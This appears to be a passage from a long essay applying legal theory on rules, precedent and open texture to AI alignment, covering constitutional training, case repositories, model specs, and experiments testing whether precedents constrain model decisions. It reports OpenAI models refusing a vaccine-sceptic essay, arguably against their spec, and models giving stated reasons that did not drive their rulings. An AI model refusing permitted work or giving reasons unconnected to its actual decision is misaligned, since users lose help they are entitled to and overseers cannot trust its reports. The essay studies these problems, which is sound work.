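The parties could guarantee the hospital a minimum and audit what the estate uses, but these rules have open texture too. Suppose the estate has asked for its usual 40 megawatts, and a waterworks that took no part in the hearing asks for 30. The formula gives the waterworks 16.7, whether or not that is enough to run its pumps.

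## What written principles and case collections give an AI system

Developers pass standards to AI models in much the same two ways that Hart's two fathers teach their sons how to behave in church. They state principles in general words, and they show the model examples of good and bad answers. The standard method for the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Nobody has to define "helpful", because the people comparing answers can recognise a helpful one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this kind of training with legal theory and describes two main objections to the training: that nobody can afford enough comparisons to cover every new situation, and that the people hired to make them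 end up deciding how the model behaves.

### Training on principles

Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022 to reduce the need for such comparisons. The developer writes an AI constitution, a set of principles that guides the training. In the original method, the model first criticises its own answers against the principles, rewrites them, and learns from the rewritten versions. A second AI model then replaces the human annotators and picks whichever of two answers follows the constitution better. The rest of the training works as before. Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources.

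Open texture enters when the second model compares two answers. Suppose it has to choose the fairer one, and the answers divide electricity differently among the hospital, the factory and the estate. The word "fairer" does not determine which answer to choose, but the model has to pick one. Caputo expects an AI judge to be more consistent than a crowd of tired people from different backgrounds, but warns that it may reflect fewer of the meanings a principle can have. Twenty annotators might have split eleven to nine over the electricity, but a single model may give the same verdict every time, which hides how close the question was.

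More detailed principles help only up to a point. Anthropic's researchers compared a detailed constitution with a single instruction to do what is "good for humanity". According to Caputo, the single principle worked well, and the resulting model was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on human feedback. Specific principles gave finer control over particular behaviours. The researchers also saw a drawback to the general principle: the AI has to interpret "good for humanity", and its interpretation probably depends in some complicated way on the text it learned from. The boy at the church door similarly relied on what he already knew about adults. The experiment is good evidence that models already have a usable sense of the clear cases, but it does not show how they will apply it to hard ones.

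Anthropic later asked about a thousand members of the public to propose and vote on principles, and trained a model on the 75 that resulted. About half of the content overlapped with its own constitution. The participants fell into two groups that disagreed strongly about some proposals, including whether AI should put the common good above individual rights. Caputo points out that in such cases only the majority's view went into the constitution. An agent sharing out scarce power would need guidance on whether to put the common good first, and people who disagree with the majority would be subject to the majority's answer.

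### Building a collection of cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes supplementing constitutions with decided cases. It describes a four-step process for building a collection, which the team tried on requests for legal advice.

The first step is to gather seed cases, which are questions someone might ask an AI system. The team collected 33, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help. In one, the owner of a popular mobile game asks what the company's legal strategy should be, given that it sells in-game items, runs advertisements and sells its users' data.

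In the second step, experts name the dimensions of each case, meaning the facts that affect which response is appropriate. The team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers, and showed them five kinds of response: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. For the game company, the dimensions the experts named included where it operated, whether any users were children, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

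In the third step, the language model GPT-4 writes variants of each seed case, changing one dimension at a time. When the team varied the advertisers' behaviour, the model wrote one case in which the advertisers collected no data, one in which they collected data but did not share it, and one in which they shared it with the company. A setting controls how many variants the model writes and how finely they differ.

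In the fourth step, members of the public rate each of the five responses to a case on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. They can also correct variants that make no sense. A finished entry contains a case and a judgment about which responses are acceptable, so an AI system can use it as a precedent.

In the second step, experts decide which respects matter before anyone has judged a variant, which settles much of what the cases were supposed to settle. The five dimensions that Feng and colleagues list for the game company are mostly about privacy, and none concerns players who spend more than they can afford. If nobody varies that fact, the ratings can't show whether people think it matters. Members of the public may edit a case's text directly, so they could add overspending themselves, but the process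 doesn't prompt them to.

The rating scales also leave out third parties. One of the seed cases on the University of Washington's project page comes from someone who let a man stay in their apartment as a favour. He won't leave, he has hit the person who took him in, and his daughter is living there too. The scales cover harm to the rater and to others who ask the same question, but not harm to the daughter if she loses her home. A repository built this way would record how an assistant should answer the person asking, but much less about how to weigh that person's interests against everyone else's.

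### Deciding from retrieved precedents

The repository paper describes a process but does not test its effect on a model. Two members of the team, Chen and Zhang, ran such a test in *Case Law Grounding* (2023), comparing decisions based on past cases with decisions based on written guidelines. One task was to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate, on a five-point scale, how toxic two demographic groups would find social media posts. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 from the demographic groups, and ran a parallel version in which language models made the decisions.

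The method first retrieves past cases that resemble the new one. It measures resemblance with text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The decision-maker, who can be a person or a model, marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. The method then derives the decision from the outcomes of the precedents.

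Decisions based on cases matched the group's actual judgments significantly better in four of the five groups. Accuracy rose by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people made the decisions and by 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. Retrieving more cases usually helped.

Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own verdicts after they had looked through the precedents. These free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on the guidelines. The improvement appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the outcome. So the precedents did constrain the participants, at least in this setting. If the participants had marked only the cases that agreed with their own opinion, as the sceptic suspects, the verdicts determined by the precedents would have been the same as the free ones.

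The setting favoured cases in two ways. Past decisions show how a community actually judges, including the unspoken norms that written guidelines often leave out, so the cases may have worked better because they contained more information about the community. There were also many earlier decisions about similar comments and posts. The experiment therefore supports using cases when there are many similar past decisions, but it doesn't test a novel conflict.

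The method also has no step for explaining why a precedent applies. Chen and Zhang left this out deliberately, because writing a full argument for every case takes too much work. In Horty's terms, they kept the facts and outcomes but not the reasons, so each case can guide fewer later ones. Their instructions for marking precedents are also slightly circular. A case counts as a precedent if its circumstances are substantially similar to those of the new case, which they explain as falling on the same side of the decision boundary. A decision-maker who doesn't know where the boundary runs would have to guess whether a case qualifies.

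Someone or something therefore makes a judgment of relevance at every stage of the two projects.

| Stage | Who or what chooses | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Seed cases | The researchers, one of them a practising lawyer | Which situations enter the collection |
| Dimensions | Legal experts | Which facts vary from case to case |
| Variants | A language model | How far each fact varies |
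| Ratings | Members of the public | Which responses are acceptable |
| Retrieval | Text embeddings | Which past cases the decision-maker sees |
| Marking precedents | The person or model deciding | Which past cases count |

Nobody makes a deliberate choice at the retrieval stage, and it could favour the wrong precedents. In Cardozo's Buick case, ranking precedents by similarity of wording would probably have put the horse-drawn carriage case ahead of the coffee urn case. Retrieving more cases would eventually bring in the urn case, but the decision-maker would still have to see why it mattered.

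### After 2023

Later work has given the idea mixed support. A research page at Bar-Ilan University summarises six experiments that compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, on about 50,000 decisions in short invented cases. The people balanced law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and tended to disregard the legal rules when told to do what was just. Giving the models precedents or asking them for reasons had little effect.

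The two findings are compatible. In the moderation task, the precedents gave a model information it otherwise lacked about how a particular community judges, and the method derived the verdict from those precedents. In the legal experiments, the models may already have had a settled way of reading the instruction, and adding a precedent did not require them to change it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The three models are also well behind current ones, which might respond to precedents differently.

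Researchers have also moved from showing cases to a finished model towards using them in training. When Caputo wrote his paper in 2024, nobody had yet trained a language model on a case repository. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) presented a safety method called case-augmented deliberative alignment. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a developer's written policies before it answers, and this version adds precedents to the policies. The word "alongside" reflects a change of emphasis since the first proposals, though the Washington team never intended cases to replace principles. The team's project page suggests that principles could help people think of cases and that a body of precedents could inform a constitution.

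### Letting principles and cases correct each other

Caputo, who has since begun working with the Washington team, gives the fullest argument for combining principles with cases. A model told to be "just" has only the rough sense of the word that it picked up from its training text, so its developers can't predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Decided cases would make the word's meaning more definite. But a model given only cases still needs a principle to identify which similarities matter, as Sunstein accepts judges do. Caputo thinks examples alone could make the relevant similarities obvious only if they covered nearly every possibility, which is impractical, and the arithmetic of forced outcomes supports him.

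He therefore proposes a cycle. People first deliberate about principles, as they did for Anthropic's public constitution. A language model then writes borderline cases for each principle, and the participants decide them and explain why. Cases that involve several principles go to people who chose different ones. If they reach the same result, they have the kind of agreement Sunstein described. The system keeps these results as fixed points for later decisions, and they make the principles more precise.

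Caputo also wants principles for resolving conflicts between principles. He takes the idea from Dworkin, who thought that political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but less so, or not at all, when serious constitutional rights are at stake. Caputo admits that nobody knows the best way to put such higher principles into a model, and calls for experiments.

Alexander's zoologist had to accept his predecessor's list even where it put whales among the fish. Under the proposal, a developer, unlike a court, can go back to the people who decided a case, show them that it conflicts with a principle they hold, and let them withdraw the case. Mistakes then need not accumulate. But a case that anyone can withdraw binds less firmly than a precedent, so the developer would need rules about who may withdraw cases and when.

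Caputo's remedy for the experts' influence is less convincing. He objects that letting experts choose the dimensions excludes the views of groups not represented among them, so he would have a language model explore the possible variations. No model can write every variation, so it would have to choose which facts to vary, and its choices would be harder to question than those of twenty lawyers whose discussion is on record. A better remedy might be to let the people affected add their own dimensions. The residents of the housing estate would probably think of home dialysis before a lawyer or a language model did.

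The cycle also cannot guarantee agreement. Suppose participants who chose "protect life" and participants who chose "treat everyone equally" both answer the model's question about whether to heat the estate or supply the half-empty hospital. If they agree, the agent can use their answer as a reference point. If they don't, it has a record of the disagreement, and a higher principle such as "basic rights come first" would not obviously help, since both the patients and the residents could appeal to it.

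*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026), a research agenda for building AI systems around legal rules and legal methods of interpretation, treats what a system should do when the law is indeterminate as an open question. Legal theory offers only a limited answer. Hart holds that judges may choose an outcome when the law is indeterminate because other rules give them that office, and Endicott thinks judges have a duty to resolve the dispute even then. Neither argument applies to an AI agent that a power company has installed. The agent may have to make a similar choice, but nobody has given it the authority to settle what the law is, and its choice would not become law for anyone else.

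### What developers tell their models about unforeseen conflicts

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions in a "chain of command" (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules rank highest. They mostly forbid things, and nobody can override them. They are followed by rules that OpenAI may vary between products, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can displace them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly waived the guideline against swearing.

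OpenAI said it spelled out so many defaults because working out behaviour from higher principles each time, though possible in theory, would be impractical and make the model less predictable. It said the detailed instructions also served as "a template for handling conflicts", since they showed how to balance goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. This is very close to what a precedent does. If two root rules conflicted, the model was to do nothing by default.

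Doing nothing is a sensible default for a chatbot that has received a dangerous request. It is less helpful to the agent with 100 megawatts to share, because leaving the current allocation in place also favours someone. The chain of command is also limited, because it ranks only the people who give instructions. It settles a dispute between a developer and a user, but the hospital, the factory and the estate may be neither. If the agent came across a resident's email asking for heat, the request might deserve attention as information but would have no authority as an instruction.

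OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models which take more consequential actions have to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. This gives the agent a reason to consider the hospital, the factory and the estate, but no order of priority among them.

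The shift from rules to judgment is smaller than it may seem. OpenAI removed mostly detailed guidance on style, and it added guidance on using context, supporting human agency and accepting oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions closely and finds the firmest prohibitions unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. He objects to the label "style" because the deletions included sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. He also regrets that a principle about controlling side effects, which often fall on third parties, has moved from the root level to the user level. A user can now explicitly override it, although the move may change little in practice.

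The new text describes two ways to fail in a case nobody anticipated. A model that follows instructions only literally is useless where people most need its abilities. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise considerations the person may have missed, such as the likelihood of regretting an angry email, and then leave the decision to them. This works well when one person is present and entitled to decide. When several parties have opposed interests, the model can't just leave the decision to them, because the question is whose wishes should prevail.

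Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new worked examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that every consideration points the same way, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If there are ten possible factors on each side, there are 1,048,576 possible situations. Under Horty's theory, an example decided for a reason made up of two factors, with nothing on the other side, settles the outcome in 256 of them, and in all 256 the other side again has nothing. If eight factors counted on the other side, the example settles 65,536. A model may learn more from an example than a strict a fortiori test allows, but hard examples still carry far more information than easy ones. A company also has the most reason to avoid publishing hard examples, because each would annoy somebody.

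Anthropic relied more on judgment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It granted that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules don't cover every situation, and Anthropic feared that training a model to follow a rule even where it helps nobody could teach the model a bad general lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic therefore kept a short list of absolute prohibitions, on things such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise explained its reasons and left the model to weigh them. It listed values that may be at stake in a decision, including privacy, autonomy and equal treatment, in no particular order. It also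 asked the model to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have increased this difference.

### Fixed rules or judgment

Both companies combine the two approaches, so in practice they must choose which decisions to settle by fixed rules. Hart's contrast between killing and careless driving is a reasonable guide. By that measure, a flat prohibition makes sense for weapons of mass destruction but not for dividing scarce electricity.

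Predictability matters more for an AI model than for a judge, because one model makes the same kind of decision for many people. A hundred judges using their own judgment make different mistakes, which an appeal court can compare, whereas a single model with a slightly wrong sense of how much a warm home matters may repeat its mistake everywhere it is used. But a bad rule would also be repeated everywhere, so this risk is at least as strong a reason to review decisions afterwards as it is to use rules.

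Fixed rules have a clearer advantage when someone wants to audit a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework, part of an effort to build AI that people can understand and help to shape. OpenAI also measures how well its models comply with it, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s in an evaluation done before the October revision. Such a score is informative where the Model Spec gives a definite answer, but where it calls for judgment, the tester must first decide what good judgment would have been. A low score may then show only that the model and the tester disagree.

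If the agent follows the formula, the pumps may stop at the waterworks that took no part in the hearing, but the company can check the result in seconds. An agent with room for judgment might keep the pumps running by taking power from the factory, and that could well be the better decision. But to audit that decision, the company would need its own view of how much water matters compared with the factory's furnace. If it already had such a view, it could have written it into the formula.

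## Whether extrapolation from cases can be told apart from free choice

Suppose the scheduler in the late-parcel example explains every decision clearly and cites a precedent for it. The company that runs it may still wonder whether the precedents made any difference, since the scheduler could have decided first and found the citations afterwards. Kripke's sceptic would say that no finite record shows which rule the scheduler is following. The company can settle for the easier question of whether the cases constrain the scheduler at all, or whether it is playing "scorer's discretion", the game in which no ruling can be wrong.

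An outsider can run five tests without looking inside the scheduler. Does it follow precedents that force an outcome? Do its reasons contradict earlier rankings? Do other interpreters who read the same cases agree with it? Do its decisions change when the cases change, but stay the same when only the names or the order of presentation change? Can someone who knows the cases predict what it will do? A scheduler could pass several of these tests while ignoring its cases.

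### Following precedents that force an outcome

The two delivery precedents force the outcome in 16 of the 32 possible situations. If the scheduler delivers where they require it to wait, we can tell without a theory of interpretation that it has departed from them. Giving the forced outcome in all 16 situations is much weaker evidence that it is following them. Two schedulers that have never seen either precedent could do the same, if one delivers unless residents would wake and the other waits unless someone's health is at stake. In the 11 unforced situations with reasons on both sides, these two schedulers always disagree.

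In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with principles instead of precedents. They took pairs of chatbot answers from two public training datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had already marked the better answer. For each pair, they determined which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. It shows conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. Consensus works like a forced outcome. Conflict leaves room for discretion within limits set by the principles, and indifference leaves discretion without those limits.

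Conflict arose in 15–20% of the pairs. The table shows how often people and models went against a consensus.

| Who chose between the answers | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3 8B before training on such rewards | 66.1% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3 8B after training on such rewards | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
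| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's score is uninformative because GPT-4o also judged which answer each principle favoured. All these models are now old. Buyl and colleagues call a choice against consensus arbitrary, but that is too strong for the human annotators. Nobody had given them these 21 principles, and a consensus may mean only that one principle favours an answer while the other twenty favour neither, so some annotators probably had a good reason that was not on the list.

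Llama's reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's choices, came fairly close to the human rate. But training the chatbot on such rewards hardly changed how often it went against a consensus. A developer who tested only the reward model would have misjudged how the chatbot chose.

### Contradicting earlier rankings

A scheduler can reach a permitted outcome for a forbidden reason, for example by waiting and citing only the driver's hours. If the company logs the facts, outcome and reason for every decision, a short program can check each new reason against the rankings recorded earlier. If they contradict each other, the scheduler has either ignored a precedent or overruled it without saying so.

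Contradictions are easy to avoid, though. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it released them because longer confinement would do more harm than good. The two decisions are consistent under Horty's theory because the length of the confinement was a new factor, even though GPT-4 seems to have weighed safety against freedom differently the second time.

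Consistency also means little when the precedents are sparse. A hundred precedents of the kind counted earlier, with ten possible factors on each side, force the outcome in at most 19.5% of situations. If all situations were equally likely, a scheduler that tossed a coin would therefore violate a precedent in fewer than one new case in ten. With twenty factors on each side, it would do so about once in ten thousand cases. The company should therefore report how many new cases fell under a precedent as well as how many violations it found. If only three of last month's thousand deliveries fell under a precedent, the absence of violations is almost no evidence that the precedents guided the scheduler's choices.

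### Agreement among independent interpreters

If five people read the same cases separately and reach the same decision, it is natural to think that the cases led them to it. The *Statutory Construction* researchers tested agreement about written rules. They adapted 56 rules from an early Anthropic constitution and asked five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with them. They measured disagreement by entropy:

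H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the panel that gave each verdict. The entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

All 56 rules were tested on 1,000 conversations. For 20 of them, the panel lacked consensus in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%. One of the two required a response to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

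These figures need some care, because a single dissenter can break a consensus. If each model departed from a shared view at random one time in ten, the panel would lack consensus in 41% of conversations. Some of the disagreement may also be about whether a rule applies at all. For example, if a chatbot gives someone a soup recipe that doesn't mention equality, whether the response "recognises" a right to equality depends on whether silence counts as a failure.

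The researchers then used the full set of 5,000 conversations to test whether instructions about interpretation reduced disagreement. For the five most disputed rules, they gave the models one of twelve instructions based on legal canons, such as to read a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

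Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. One Qwen model judged the conversations under each of the twelve instructions, and another rewrote five rules to reduce the disagreement. Average entropy on the 5,000 conversations had been between 0.27 and 0.41, depending on the rule, and it fell below 0.1 for all five. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in the rules' meaning.

After one of the rewrites, the readings agree partly because the new rule requires less. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe plainly satisfies the new rule but arguably fails the old one. The change may well be an improvement, but it settles the disputed conversations by changing the standard, so it doesn't show that the old rule had a correct reading that the models had missed.

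More capable models also disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. The responses of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI diverged markedly on over 70,000 requests. The researchers also asked three models to judge whether OpenAI's models had complied with the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on 68–77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

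In one disputed case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model under test supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this compliant because everything in the curriculum was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions violated the requirement to be accurate. Both are reasonable readings of "accurate", and the Model Spec's text evidently did not lead these judges to the same one.

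Agreement can be as hard to interpret as disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this refusal violates the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The models' agreement can't settle whether it does, because they have the same developer and similar training.

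Legal questions give further evidence of this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarised 500 American appeals on which the judges had split, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 who should win. Each pair of models gave the same answer in 70–79% of cases, but each model agreed with the court in only 46–54%. The models may have agreed with each other because they learned from similar legal texts. The summaries may also have favoured one side in a way the court's full record did not.

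A company that wants to know what its case set contributes needs a comparison. It could give some interpreters the cases along with the new situation, and others only the new situation. If 80% of the interpreters agree with the cases and 79% agree without them, the cases have added almost nothing. Disagreement does not prove that interpreters are choosing freely, since Dworkin would say that one of two conflicting readings may be wrong.

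### Changing the cases and changing nothing relevant

Reversing the precedents would identify the two schedulers that had never seen them, because their decisions would not change. The test should also include a change to something irrelevant, since a decision that depends on the cases should change when the precedents are reversed but not when an irrelevant detail is altered.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The versions varied both how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, sympathy for the defendant did not affect the model's decisions, although it had influenced the human judges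 at the margins.

By this test, GPT-4o did better than the judges if sympathy is irrelevant, but many people think a court may properly consider it. Names and the order of arguments clearly belong on the list of things that shouldn't matter. Deciding whether most other factors belong there requires the same judgment of relevance that the cases were supposed to supply.

A November 2026 experiment used newer models and separated the facts of past cases from their outcomes. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to decide customers' requests under written policies. In one request, a customer wants a refund for a computer game because an update removed a mode the shop had advertised. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund only for less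 than two hours of play and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw this request alongside three near-copies, each with a recorded decision. It approved the refund in none of six attempts when the three cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same three cases were marked "approve".

Across 65 such close calls, changing the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points. The rise was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, which was tested only on invented policies. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect, as DeepSeek's approval rates show.

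| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Past facts support approval | Past facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Yao and colleagues suggest that a request may look weaker beside stronger ones. A fortiori reasoning also explains part of the pattern. In one of the weak past cases, the customer had bought the same game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. If the shop refunded that customer, it can hardly refuse this one, and approval was highest when weak past requests had succeeded. If the shop refused people who had played for only an hour, it has even more reason to refuse someone who played for three, and approval was lowest when strong past requests had failed. The other two combinations don't settle the new request, since a refund after one hour's play, for example, doesn't commit the shop to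 a refund after three.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Past requests with no recorded decision aren't precedents, yet their facts still moved approval by 26 points. A forced outcome should also be close to certain, and 73.6% is well short of that, although the past cases differed from the new ones in several details and were not always weaker in every respect. DeepSeek seems to have partly followed the precedents, as a lawyer would, and partly judged the new requests by contrast with the past ones.

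Changing the order of presentation is a cleaner test because nobody thinks it should matter. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and twenty model set-ups acted as judges. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the set-up.

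Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models don't always repeat their answers. Suttle and Lillis compare the changes with how often a model gave its most common answer without reading any arguments. That comparison needs adjusting, because a model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time can still differ between two runs in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 14.7%, of cases. The table includes this adjustment for six of the judges. Its last column shows how often each one changed its original answer after reading only an argument for the other side.

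| Judge | Winner changed when the order changed | Most to expect from repetition alone | Switched after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 14.7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 16.4% | 14.7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 13.0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 5.8% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 21.1% | 75% |
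| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 40.3% | 82% |

The order may not have affected Gemini, but it clearly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Claude was the most consistent of the six when it had no arguments to read.

GPT-5-nano probably seemed to have firm views only because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. Suttle and Lillis measured how much better the more skilful advocates did before each judge, and the advantage was smallest before this model. But the model also changed its winner more often than random choice would have, and it accepted most one-sided arguments.

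Researchers have also varied personal details and wording. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that prestige swayed models less than it sways people, but that models tended more than people to see victims as virtuous. The results differed considerably between models and between runs. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied the form of questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words while keeping their content as constant as possible, and urges caution about using models to answer them.

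### Whether the stated reason made the difference

Checking reasons for contradictions is of little use if the reasons did not influence the decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model the same 500 questions twenty times, in identical words and with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently.

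The answer to one question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models found that it did when they struck the restriction down and that it did not when they upheld it. Each answer gives a respectable reason, but a reader who saw only one would learn very little about why the model had chosen that side. Suttle and Lillis noticed a cruder failure in a few of their trials, where a model's final line named a winner that its reasoning seemed to reject.

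The company can learn more by changing the facts in the scheduler's stated reason than by reading the reason. If the stated reason for delivering is the recipient's health, the company can remove the health problem from the case and see whether the scheduler now waits. It can then restore the health problem and change facts that the stated reason left out. The results can still mislead if either of two reasons would have been enough. If a broken promise would also have justified delivery, the scheduler will deliver even without the health problem, although health may have been its real reason the first time.

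In one run of the refund experiment, for example, where the past cases were recorded as "approve", DeepSeek explained that the removal of the advertised mode was a valid ground for a refund, "as in similar past cases". The mention of past cases was accurate, since changing only their outcomes had changed the decision. But the validity of the complaint can't by itself explain the approval, because DeepSeek also refused a refund for the same complaint under the same policy.

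Hart cared more about whether a judge could defend a ruling by a rule she accepts than about what first went through her mind. That is reasonable for a judge who will sit for years and must follow the rule she announced, but it is riskier for a model that can defend the opposite ruling equally well on the next run. The model's recorded reason may have had no effect on its ruling, so it may not help predict what the model will do next.

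### Whether outsiders can predict the decision

If the cases guide an agent, someone who knows them should be able to predict its decisions better than someone who doesn't. But predictions can be accurate for other reasons. Mistral Small sided with the party it heard second in 65% of trials, so someone who knew only the order of the arguments could have predicted that share of its rulings. Knowing which company developed a model can also help predict its decisions. When Zhang and colleagues gave models requests that set values against each other, Claude models tended towards ethical responsibility, Gemini models towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok towards efficiency.

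*The Judge Variable* (2025) offers a way to separate these influences. It proposes training one model on a particular judge's past decisions and another on similar cases from many judges, then comparing their answers to the same case. A company could adapt this by asking two people to predict its agent's decisions. One would see only the case set, and the other would also see how the agent had behaved in situations the cases left open. If the second person did much better, the agent would have settled leanings that don't come from the cases.

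Such leanings need not be improper. Hart's conscientious judge has them, and they make her choice predictable even though the law allows others. Poor predictions are also ambiguous, because the agent might be choosing at random or might have noticed a relevant fact that the predictor missed. Repeating the same case helps to distinguish these explanations, because an agent with a good reason should find it again.

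Most of these experiments also restrict what a model can do. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that audits of fixed responses miss choices that a model makes only in deployment. Buyl and colleagues asked which of two ready-made answers was better. A deployed model writes its own answer, or it might ask a question, refuse, or help with only part of the request. These choices are also ways of applying a principle, and in a long conversation each one affects what the model can sensibly do next.

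Razeghi turns this into a bound. Let *L* be the largest possible penalty for a bad response, and let *TV* be the total variation distance between the audited responses and those the model produces in use. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

|average penalty in use − average penalty in the audit| ≤ 2 × *L* × *TV*

Suppose the model asks a clarifying question in 30% of real conversations but never in the audit. The distance is then at least 0.3, and the audit's estimate of the failure rate could be wrong by 30 percentage points. The bound gives only the largest possible error, and Razeghi reports no experiment that measures the actual error. But the argument is still a good reason for the company to test its scheduler on live requests, because an agent that must choose between "deliver" and "wait" in a test might telephone the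 recipient in practice.

Razeghi also denies that judgment of this kind is unconstrained discretion. A principle can rule out many responses without selecting one, which is close to Hart's position. The tests can support the view that a particular agent's judgment is constrained in this way if its choices stay within what the cases allow, respond to changes in them, and are unaffected by irrelevant details. They can't show that its choice among the remaining options was the only correct one.

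### Turning a free choice into a later constraint

Even if nothing determined the scheduler's choice tonight, the company can record it as a precedent and hold the scheduler to it tomorrow. The reason the scheduler gives determines how many later cases this precedent settles, as the late parcel showed. If the scheduler always cites every factor that favours its choice, it leaves more later cases open, and the company could ask it to cite fewer factors.

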